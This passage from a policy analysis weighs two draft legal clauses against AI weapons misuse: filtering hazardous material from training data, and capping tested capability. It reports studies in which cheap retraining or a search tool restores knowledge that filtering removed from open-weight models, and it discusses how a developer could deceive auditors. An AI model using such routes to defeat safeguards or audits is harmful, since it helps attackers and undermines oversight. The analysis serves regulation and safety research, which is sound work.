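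The attacked models remained below the unfiltered one, so the $50 did not quite buy a full reversal. But even $500 would deter few people serious about building a weapon. More importantly, the estimate covers only computing, so it applies to an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model. O'Brien and colleagues used papers that the makers of the benchmark had already gathered and labelled. Someone seeking real weapons knowledge would have to find the material and judge whether it was correct, and a person who can do that has less need of the model's help.

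This is why O'Brien and colleagues claim "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness". They hope a filter will be enough against people who have little data, but do not expect it to survive unlimited retraining on good data. That hope is more reasonable for chatbots than for protein models, because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that governments may need to control access to the models, or to the data that would restore the missing abilities. Their results somewhat support controls on data, since the models needed examples from a viral family to perform well on that family.

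It's unclear whether retraining a model to recover filtered capabilities will get harder as models grow. In the protein study, recovery took three to six times as much computing at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, and a larger share of the computing used in the original training. The team thinks the computing required could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But Rathi and Radford saw the share fall as their text models grew. A law that relied on the cost of retraining would need much better evidence than this, and would have to allow for cheaper chips and better methods of attack.

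O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This made the models slightly slower to relearn the subject, but it often raised their scores on the hazard questions. The team suspects that text resembling biology helped the models guess the answers.

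### Models that can look things up

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that a search tool supplies. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance when they had to answer from memory, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they could read the summary first.

Circuit breaking did better here. Models with that safeguard failed to answer correctly even when given the summary, so filtering and circuit breaking partly cover each other's weaknesses. But every defence, alone or combined, failed when the team both retrained the model and gave it the text. A legislature has to assume that users of an open-weight model can do both.

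How much this weakens the case for filtering depends on what an attacker would find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search turns up the dangerous information, the person could have found it without the model, which limits the model's uplift (the improvement over what people can do with existing tools). This argument has some merit, but it is strongest for isolated facts. A model can also explain a difficult paper to a novice, combine it with others and help when lab work goes wrong, and these experiments did not test that kind of help.

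For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. The developer could train a filtered model for everyone and let approved biologists connect it to a database of the missing material. Rathi and Radford suggest that the developer could instead train the missing subjects back into a copy for trusted users. They found that this would be fairly efficient for the developer but still expensive for an outsider. Other researchers are developing methods to confine the dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model, so that one training run could produce both versions.

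### Why Anthropic chose other safeguards

Anthropic's published experiment was encouraging, but the company did not make filtering its main defence against chemical and biological misuse. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, explained why on X in 2026. He agreed that filtering's main advantage is that a model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks, even to someone who tricks it or steals its weights. But filters that removed only information directly about these weapons had relatively small effects, and broader ones had mixed results. He thought better results would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that models would become far less useful to scientists. He also expected the problem to grow as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried to filter that kind of data too, but this did not provide enough assurance. It preferred classifiers that screen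 users' questions and the model's answers, because it can update them whenever someone finds a new way around them.

Kyle O'Brien, speaking for himself, replied that such accounts are useful but that outsiders need more evidence before they decide for or against filtering. He asked how much knowledge of harmless science the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous capability, and whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a filter with several stages. He also asked whether the company had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, which had prevented most of the damage in his own project. It also matters whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts. His most basic question was whether Anthropic had run these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

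Wei's account of narrow filters fits the published numbers, since two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained after filtering in the study by Chen and colleagues. His claim about broad filters is harder to assess. O'Brien's models kept their college-level biology, but Wei is worried about the work of professional scientists, which models of that size could hardly have helped with anyway. O'Brien replies that most people do not need such help. A developer could give nearly all its users a filtered model and reserve the full one for registered biologists, who would bear the inconvenience of registering. Training much larger models on filtered data and testing them on real laboratory problems could settle the matter. O'Brien said that EleutherAI wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the computing power.

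Wei's point about tools implies that developers need to monitor a model's conversations even if they filter its training data, because the model may be able to look up whatever is missing from its weights. If the monitoring works, the filter seems to add little. Rathi and Radford offer a reason to keep both. A filtered model would have to reason at length about the missing subject before it could help, which gives a monitor more text in which to spot the danger. A filter would also offer some protection if someone stole the weights.

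Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of model in mind. Wei was describing a company that controls access to its model and can watch how people use it. O'Brien was mainly concerned with open-weight models, for which a safeguard that costs $50 to attack may still be the best one available. This is a reason to limit a filtering requirement to open-weight models, or at least to treat the two kinds differently.

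In the discussion that followed, one participant claimed that Anthropic had already filtered weapons material out of Claude Opus 4's training data to keep the model below the company's own danger threshold, and that the model had not ended up clearly below it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) confirms the second claim. In one trial, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to the model scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, but it considered the result too close to that limit to rule the danger out. It applied stricter safeguards as a precaution and has said that it may relax them if it concludes that the model is below the threshold.

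The system card does not support the first half of the claim. In the passage on training data, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including classification and the removal of duplicates, but does not specify what it removed. Nor does it mention a filter for weapons material in the chapter on weapons tests. It describes the training data of its newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 in similarly general terms. Even if the claim is right, it reveals little about how well filtering works. There is no unfiltered Opus 4 for comparison, so filtering may have made the model considerably less dangerous or barely changed it.

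Other companies have disclosed no more about their filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had published by 2025 and found several that mentioned filtering harmful content, including OpenAI for its open-weight model gpt-oss. None gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked the effect.

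## Writing and checking a filtering requirement

Clause A bars the weapons-related material defined in Schedule 1 from training data. To comply, a company would have to make about eight decisions before it could run a filter, and different choices lead to very different results. O'Brien and colleagues used the same word search and classifier to build several filters that removed between 0.94% and 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A developer could plausibly claim that any of these filters satisfied clause A.

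### The choices behind one sentence

The hardest choice is which subject matter to filter. O'Brien's team avoided it by using an existing collection of papers as its definition of hazardous biology, and warns that anyone who draws such boundaries for a real product usually leaves grey areas that others can exploit. The word list shows how broad a definition can become. A random hundred of its 6,178 terms include bioinformatics, inactivated vaccine and Taq DNA polymerase, a standard laboratory enzyme for copying DNA. If Schedule 1 defines the subject only as "weapons-related", one developer will remove weapons manuals while another removes much of virology, and a court would struggle to fault either.

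The schedule also has to cover more than one kind of text. Almost all of O'Brien and colleagues' labelled examples were scientific papers, and they worried that a classifier trained on these would miss the same facts in a lecture transcript, news article or exam question. They had a language model rewrite the papers in those three forms and added labels for about 75,000 web pages. Their training data was in English. A filter tested only on English papers may catch very little in a Russian lecture.

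A drafter then has to say which stages of training the clause covers. In the same project, the last phase used only 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, but about 30% of it was academic text. Some companies call this phase "midtraining", so a clause about "pretraining data" might miss the part richest in science. The clause should cover every stage, as China's standard does. It should also cover synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. Otherwise a developer could filter its web pages and then train on an unfiltered model's answers, which may restore the knowledge.

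A filtering rule can apply to whole documents or to individual tokens. Models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages. A rule about whole documents handles such fragments badly, especially in long texts. The classifier in O'Brien's project, for example, scored long texts in chunks and rejected the whole document if any chunk's score was too high.

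If the clause allows token filtering, it has to define "remove". Rathi and Radford tried both blanking out medical tokens and loss masking, in which the model still reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Retraining the model to restore its medical ability took about four times as many tokens after blanking out as after masking, so a developer that chose masking would comply with a loosely worded clause but get much less protection. Token filtering doesn't require a regulator to label every word, because classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse.

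A filtering requirement needs to set numbers for recall and the false-positive rate, and those numbers mean little without a fixed test set. The word search that O'Brien and colleagues used had a recall of 98.2%. Their reported figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 70% of the harmless documents in the same test, which included a lot of general biology and many web pages chosen because the search had flagged them. In the pretraining data, it flagged only 8.42% of all documents. A developer that could choose its own test set could therefore report almost any false-positive rate. If the requirement also left the classifier's cut-off open, the developer could change how much it removed. When the team raised its cut-off from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of documents removed from the last phase of training fell from 4.96% to 2.02%.

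Removing flagged data also leaves a gap in the training data. When the team refilled the last phase of training with approved science, the model averaged 57.9% across four general tests, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model and 55.5% for a version with everything flagged removed. These differences are small and come from single training runs, but they suggest that replacement is worth requiring. Without instructions, a developer might fill the gap with whatever data is cheapest.

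Someone has to keep the detailed list of forbidden material. If the list is public and precise enough to enforce, people can also use it to find which papers and terms matter most. If it is secret, companies can't check their own compliance or easily contest a penalty. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the documents they had removed, and the WMDP benchmark's collection of hazardous papers is available only to people who register. A law could similarly require the subjects to be published, while a public body keeps the detailed definitions and test documents and shows them to vetted staff at each developer. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. If the clause doesn't assign this job, every developer will write its own list and the regulator will have no common standard. The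 clause should also specify which version applies if the list changes during a training run that lasts months.

Finally, the clause needs a duty to keep records, or the original data may be gone by the time an auditor arrives. A second draft might read:

> Clause A. (1) A developer shall filter any text for Schedule 1 material before using it at any stage of a model's training, whether a person or a machine wrote the text.
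>
> (2) The filter shall remove at least [95]% of the Schedule 1 material in the regulator's test set and at most [1]% of the other material.
>
> (3) The developer shall keep the original data, the filter, its settings and the removed material for [five] years, under the security conditions in Schedule 3.

### What the percentages mean for a large dataset

The numbers in brackets look strict, but hazardous text is rare and training datasets are huge. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer has 10 trillion tokens and that 0.01% of them are hazardous. A filter that exactly meets the second draft would do this:

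| Illustrative example | Before filtering | Removed | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tokens | 1 billion | 950 million | 50 million |
| Harmless tokens | 9,999 billion | About 100 billion | About 9,900 billion |

Less than 1% of what the filter removes is hazardous. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to only about 9%. The errors will also fall more heavily on biology than on cookery or football. If the life sciences made up 2% of the dataset and all the errors fell there, the filter would remove half of the harmless life-science text and still meet a 1% limit on false positives. A drafter could prevent this by setting a separate limit for the sciences closest to weapons work.

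The 50 million hazardous tokens left behind may also matter. They are about a sixth of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their retraining attacks, though they would be scattered through a long training run, so a model would probably learn less from each. A fixed recall figure protects less as datasets grow, since 95% recall on 20 trillion tokens would leave 100 million. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite research on data poisoning, the deliberate insertion of bad training data, which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. They infer that larger models need more accurate classifiers. This favours a cap on the amount of hazardous text left over rather than a percentage, but nobody has established a safe amount.

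### Ways to audit the data

An auditor can check compliance by reading a random sample of the filtered data, but when hazardous documents are rare, finding none in a few thousand is very weak evidence of filtering. Suppose that 0.01% of the original documents were hazardous, and that the auditor reads 4,000, the number that people must read under China's standard. The auditor would have a 67% chance of finding nothing hazardous even if the developer did no filtering (0.9999^4,000), and about a 98% chance after a filter that removes 95% of the hazardous documents.

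To show with 95% confidence that hazardous documents are rarer than a given rate, an auditor has to find none in a sample whose size is about three divided by that rate. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000, the rate with no filter, takes about 30,000 documents. At a minute each, that is 500 hours of reading, which is feasible for a regulator. Ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million documents and 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 years for one person working full-time. The filter in the second draft would fail that test anyway, because it leaves about five hazardous documents per million and the auditor would expect to find about 15 in the sample. A drafter who wants fewer than one per million has to require a recall above 99%.

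Auditors can read fewer documents by sampling where hazardous text is most likely to be. If they used a word search like O'Brien's and sampled only the flagged documents, roughly 8% of the total, they would need to read about 250,000 documents instead of 3 million. But they would learn nothing about hazardous documents that contain none of the search terms.

Auditors could learn more from the material the developer discarded. In the example, nearly 1% of it is hazardous, so a random sample of 4,000 discarded documents should include about 38 hazardous ones. If the auditor finds none, the filter probably did not work. This check takes little work, but it shows only what the filter caught and requires the developer to store a large collection of dangerous text securely.

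To measure what the filter misses, an auditor can plant known hazardous documents in a copy of the original data and count how many get through. If the filter catches all of 59 planted documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that its recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches, exceeds 95%. But a filter with a recall of 98.2% would pass that test only about a third of the time. With 300 planted documents and up to eight misses allowed, the same filter would pass about nine times in ten. The planted documents should be real and varied, since Anthropic's researchers found that the classifier that did best on model-written test documents made a poor filter for web pages. The developer must not know which documents were planted.

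An auditor can rerun the filter on part of the original data and compare the output with the developer's files. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips to filter their data. At that speed, 10 trillion tokens would take about a month, and a random 1% sample would take under seven hours. For a regulator with few staff, a partial rerun and a test with planted documents would probably reveal the most for the effort.

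A dishonest developer could show the auditor a filtered dataset and train on the original. Logs of which files went into training help only if the auditor can tie them to the finished model. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a way to verify a training run afterwards, but it guarantees only that the run used the data provided, not that the data was free of harmful material.

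*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. In one method, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices during training. In another, the verifier detects whether a given document was in the data by exploiting the tendency of models to temporarily fit their training text too closely. In experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of cheating. A regulator could use them to check whether a model was trained on any paper from a forbidden list. But the verifier can test only for documents it already has, so the procedures can't show that a dataset contains no hazardous material.

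### Does the clause freeze the technique?

Critics of technology standards say that firms stop looking for better methods once the law prescribes one, a common complaint about US rules that in effect required power stations to install scrubbers. The problem has already arisen in AI. Two methods published since December 2025 aim for the same result as filtering but train the model on the hazardous material, so clause A would prohibit both.

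The earlier one is selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues developed in a research programme run by Anthropic. After each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which indicates how to adjust every parameter to improve the model's predictions. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled hazardous changes only the reserved part. For some of the text labelled harmless, the developer switches the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole network. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero, which removes most of what the model learned about the unwanted subject.

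This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than a filter does. Once the reserved part has specialised, hazardous text that the classifier missed mostly changes that part too. The team tested this on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. The team left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the reserved part was deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than 1 million tokens. The method could greatly reduce the harm from the 50 million missed tokens in the example above, though Spanish is much easier to separate from English than weapons work is from ordinary virology.

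The team then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. It compared the method with a filter that dropped biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Retraining it to its original level took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as after the strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million after the weaker one. The masked model needed 5 to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

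*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. A batch of virology text runs through the main network and the virology module. It always changes the module, but in the main experiments it changed the main network only about half the time. Removing a module later removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject, so a single training run can produce several models, such as one without the virology module and another without the cybersecurity module.

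With complete labels, GRAM performed about as well as filtering in tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the largest sizes were trained only once. GRAM's main advantage was that producing five versions of a model took a fifth of the computing needed to train five filtered models. GRAM also did better when half of the labels were missing. The filtered model then predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model trained with 85% of the computing, compared with 60% for GRAM. Both figures are far from zero, partly because a model can predict much of any text from general knowledge of the language.

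These results support the objection, but they don't yet show that clause A would greatly reduce safety. Both teams measured how well models predict text, not whether they have dangerous skills, and their models were far smaller than the leading ones. Roland and colleagues don't know how post-training would affect the separation between modules. They also warn that it may be impossible for any method to separate a dangerous subject cleanly from a useful one if the two overlap a great deal. A developer that can label its data well and wants a single model would gain little from either method today. A developer that has poor labels, or wants to offer a full version to approved biologists, would lose more under clause A.

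A drafter can make room for such methods with an "equivalent method" clause:

> (4) A developer may train a model on Schedule 1 material if the developer confines what the model learns from that material to identified parts of the model, deletes those parts before release, and shows that, both before and after the retraining in Schedule 4, the released model is no better at Schedule 1 subjects than a comparable model trained on filtered data.

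The requirement to delete is essential for open-weight models. Roland and colleagues fully restored a subject by turning its module back up, and anyone could do the same with a published model whose module was only switched off. The developer of a closed model may want to keep the module for trusted users, which the clause does not allow. If the drafter relaxes the clause, the full model will be on the developer's servers, and anyone who stole the weights could get the knowledge too.

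Proving equivalence is harder. A full-size filtered model for comparison would cost as much as the original, so regulators would probably have to accept comparisons between smaller models and assume that the results hold at full size. Schedule 4 should also require more retraining than the GRAM experiments, which used about half a million tokens on each removed subject. The attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens. Sampling the training data would not help because the hazardous text is supposed to be there. An auditor would have to check the labels and the training code, and then test the finished model.

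Clause (4) therefore answers the lock-in objection only for methods that confine knowledge to removable parts. Other methods would still be illegal, and extending the clause to any method with equally good results would turn it into a performance standard. Either way, the regulator needs a reliable test of what a model can do, which is mostly unnecessary when inspecting data and filters. This test is easier than the one in clause B because it only has to show which of two models knows more, so nobody has to decide what score is dangerous.

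## Setting a limit on capability

Clause B forbids a developer to release a model that scores above a set level on hazardous-capability tests. Its drafter has to decide what the tests should measure, what should happen to a model above the level, what testers should compare the model with, and what the level should be based on. Anthropic and OpenAI have already made most of these decisions in their policies, so we can roughly estimate how clause B would affect models now on sale.

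### What the limit applies to

A limit can apply to the hazardous knowledge in a model, how much the model helps a novice, or what the deployed system will do with its safeguards running.

Knowledge is the easiest to measure, because a multiple-choice test is enough. A model trained on well-filtered data would probably pass. But it would pass even if users could give it a search tool to look up the missing facts, which O'Brien and colleagues found to be nearly as good as knowing them. A limit on how much a model helps novices would catch this, because testers would give people the model with its usual tools and measure how much further they got. It would also catch a model that knows few facts about weapons but is very good at explaining why an experiment failed. However, such tests need human volunteers, time and money.

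A limit on the deployed system takes the developer's safeguards into account. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Under a limit on what the underlying model knows, both products would pass or both would fail, whereas Fable could pass a limit on the deployed system that Mythos fails.

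| Product | Limit on knowledge | Limit on help to novices, safeguards off | Limit on the deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model with full knowledge and strong screening of conversations | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Closed model trained on filtered data, with a search tool | Passes | Depends on what the tool finds | Depends on the tool and the screening |
| Open-weight model with full knowledge, trained to refuse | Fails | Fails | Passes as shipped |

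The last cell of the table shows why a limit on deployed systems leaves out open-weight models. Such a model may refuse every dangerous request when tested, but a week later someone may publish a copy that refuses none. The drafter could tell testers to strip the safeguards first, but the limit would then apply to the bare model instead of the deployed system. Open-weight models therefore need a separate test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, includes such a test. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, its testers should retrain the model as an attacker might.

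### A ban or a trigger

Clause B is a ban, whereas the capability thresholds that developers set for themselves trigger further duties. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model past a threshold once it had put the required safeguards in place and reassessed the model.

OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release and keep the model more secure during development. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated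 or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI says it will halt development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

That halt can be short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, then judged the model safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch two days later. A ban at Critical that covered cybersecurity would have kept Astra off the market regardless of its safeguards.

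Anthropic's two thresholds are CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological. In Anthropic's plain-language version, a CB-1 model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the policy, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background and limits the definition to weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's public evidence on Mythos 5.1, describes a CB-2 model as one that a well-resourced team can use in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy them. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not do this.

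With a trigger, most of the argument is about safeguards, and somebody has to judge whether they are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. One commentator, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards don't say how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A law could set that standard, but the regulator would then be reviewing a plan, which brings all the difficulties of a management-based rule.

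A ban avoids that argument but makes the measurement of capability matter more. Anthropic cautiously "treats" its models as CB-1, so it can apply the safeguards without first proving that a model crossed the line. This caution is easy for a company that has already built the safeguards. If crossing the line meant losing the product, the same company would have a strong incentive to conclude that the model was just below it.

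The drafter could also set two thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that many industries regulate risk this way. Above the upper threshold, the activity is forbidden whatever it would cost to stop. Between the two, a firm must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For AI, that could mean a ban at something like CB-2 and a duty to have safeguards from CB-1 upwards. For open-weight models, the lower threshold might also amount to a ban, because so few safeguards remain effective after release.

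### What a ban would do to models on sale

A ban at CB-1 would remove much of what Anthropic sells. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both from September 2026, as CB-1 models, as it did Claude Opus 5 in July. It treats even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model released in October for jobs such as summarising documents, as CB-1, and none of these models reaches CB-2.

| Where the ban starts | Models that the developer places there | Effect of a ban on release |
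|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | All four leave the market |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | None of those four, nor Mythos 5.1 | No change yet |
| OpenAI's High | ChatGPT Agent, as a precaution | Would have stopped its release in 2025, and probably that of stronger models since |
| OpenAI's Critical | No announced case in biology or chemistry | No change yet |

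Haiku is not a leading model, but on four automated tests related to CB-1 it scored about the same as or higher than the larger Claude Sonnet 5. If small, cheap models now reach this level, a ban at CB-1 would affect ordinary office software more than the most capable models. It would also come too late for some open-weight models, which are close enough behind the best closed models that some have probably reached the level that worried Anthropic in Claude Opus 4, and a ban cannot recall copies that people already have.

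A ban at CB-2 would not take any products off the market today, but it might soon. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Legislators who want to act before a model reaches the threshold, without removing existing products, would find CB-2 the easier of the two limits to enact. But it would not address the more ordinary danger of a novice making a type of weapon that already exists.

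These effects depend on what the drafter chose to limit. Anthropic classifies models by what they can do before safeguards are added. If clause B instead limits what the deployed system can do, all four Claude models could stay on sale, provided the screening withstands attempts to get around it.

### The baseline

OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from "tools available in 2021", before chatbots were widely available. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 used the internet alone as its baseline. Someone drafting a limit could also compare a new model with the best one already on sale, or skip the comparison and cap the share of novices who succeed.

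If the law compares a new model with existing ones, the baseline rises with every release. The comparison sounds reasonable because a model that adds nothing to existing ones does little further harm, but small permitted increases can add up. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and that the law lets a new model raise this by up to 5 percentage points over the best existing model. Five successive models that each add 4 points would all be legal, and 30% of novices would succeed with the last one. If the baseline were fixed at the internet alone, the second model would already exceed the limit, because 18% of novices would succeed with it.

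Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies may count even the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. OpenAI already has a limited provision of this sort, which lets it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit that it is doing so, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable in a voluntary policy, but copying the provision into law would let the least careful developer influence everyone's obligations.

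Anthropic also compares its models with one another. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable model, and it reasoned that Haiku 5.5 was below CB-2 because stronger models were. This is a sensible way to reduce testing, as long as someone has tested the stronger model against a fixed threshold. Otherwise, one early mistake could carry through a long series of comparisons.

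A fixed baseline, however, gets harder to reproduce over time. Search engines now give AI-written answers, and much of the web is AI-written too, so testers in 2027 who wanted to reproduce a 2021 baseline would need to give the control group an archived or restricted version of the internet. A fixed baseline can also lead to a ban on a model that is no more dangerous than what everybody already has. If an open-weight model has permanently brought novices to 18%, banning a closed one that also brings them to 18% achieves very little.

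Capping the absolute success rate is simpler and cheaper because it needs no control group. But the rate includes people who would have succeeded without the model, so if the tasks are easy, the cap could ban a model that gave no help at all. A workable compromise is to set the baseline by law and let the regulator change it on stated dates and for published reasons, so that any change is deliberate.

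The rule should state the allowed increase in the success rate in percentage points. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a rule that allowed a model to double the success rate would allow both a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 30% to 60%.

### From a tolerated risk to a number

None of the thresholds described so far includes a probability of harm, though regulators in other industries often start from one. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British regulators consider a nuclear plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and they consider a chance below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable".

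Koessler and colleagues describe how to turn such a figure into a capability threshold. The regulator first states the risk it will tolerate, then builds a risk model of the steps between a model's abilities and the harm. Finally, it finds the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. Koessler and colleagues think companies setting thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to catastrophe and paid too little attention to how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict.

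An invented example shows how the calculation might go. OpenAI's tests divide the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose that ten groups of novices seriously try each year, and that each group has a 10% chance of getting through each stage. The chance of getting through all five is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a legislature will accept one extra successful attack per thousand years as the price of having the model. If *q* is the chance of passing each stage with the model's help, the condition is:

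10 × (*q*^5 − 0.1^5) ≤ 0.001

This gives a *q* of about 16%. The limit in clause B would then be a rise from 10% to 16% at each stage. The trouble is how much the answer depends on the assumptions:

| Extra attacks tolerated per year | Groups trying per year | Success at each stage without the model | Highest success allowed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 11.5% |
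| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 21% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 10% | 10.02% |

Nobody knows how many groups attempt an attack. Intelligence agencies have some idea, and the companies know more about what the models can do, but neither has complete information. The tolerated risk is just as uncertain. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of what regulators accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people, and the figures range from 1 in a million a year down to 1 in 100 billion. Even the most lenient of these figures, used in the last row of the table, allows a rise of only 0.02 percentage points, which no trial with human volunteers could detect. A legislature that wants a testable limit would have to tolerate more risk than these regulators do, or count other obstacles to an attack, such as safeguards, controls on materials and the police.

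The calculation also simplifies by treating the stages as independent and assuming that every group uses the model. Companies might find it convenient to estimate risk over 12 months, but Koessler and colleagues note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so a one-year window could miss it.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform a capability threshold but not determine it. That seems right for clause B as well. The arithmetic can't produce a reliable limit, but to do it a legislature has to write down assumptions it would otherwise leave unstated, and critics can then challenge them one at a time. Koessler and colleagues also suggest giving each stage of the estimate to a different assessor, so that no single person produces the final figure and it is harder for a company to steer. The uplift Anthropic judged acceptable for Claude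 Opus 4 was a number of this kind, and a regulator could reasonably ask to see the assumptions behind it.

With these decisions made, a second draft might read:

> Clause B. (1) A developer shall not release a model that, with its safeguards switched off, raises the share of novices who complete the tasks in Schedule 2 by more than [5] percentage points.
>
> (2) Testers shall measure the increase against the tools listed in Schedule 5, which the regulator shall review every [two] years.
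>
> (3) A developer that keeps the model's weights secret may instead show that the deployed system, with its safeguards on, stays within the limit.
>
> (4) A developer that intends to publish the weights shall have the model tested after the retraining in Schedule 4.

Paragraph (3) works only while the weights stay secret, so a stricter draft would allow the exception only for developers that meet a set standard for protecting weights from theft.

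### What a limit does better than a filter, and where it goes wrong

Nobody knows how much a model would learn from the hazardous text that a filter misses, but testing the finished model would give some indication. The test would also cover anything hazardous that the model learned in post-training, inferred from other information or found with a search tool.

Developers could meet the limit by filtering, by gradient masking or GRAM, or by not training the model to be good at the subject. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi writes that Opus 5 is weaker at dangerous biology and cyber offence than Anthropic's strongest models partly because the company avoided relevant training. Under Clause A, a developer would get no credit for avoiding such training.

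Scientists have the most obvious reason to object. A model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus can probably help a vaccine researcher too, and a ban takes it away from both. Choosing the tasks carefully answers part of this objection, because a limit on what novices can do with known weapons does not have to restrict a model's help to experts on other problems. Paragraph (3) would also let a developer keep the full model and screen its conversations, and OpenAI holds that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. But screening can hinder science too. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on Opus 5.5, which are broader than those on Opus 5, also limit access to biology research that could do good. Open-weight models can't rely on screening, so for them the objection remains largely unanswered.

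Developers will complain that they learn whether a model passes only after they have paid to train it. A firm whose model fails will fight hard against the result, and a government may hesitate to enforce it. Firms can reduce this risk by testing unfinished versions, which OpenAI's framework provides for when a model might be dangerous before release. If an early test finds a problem, the firm can change the data or the training while that is still fairly cheap. The fear of a late failure also gives developers a reason to filter early, even if no law requires it. A late failure is hardest on small firms, which can't afford to train a model twice.

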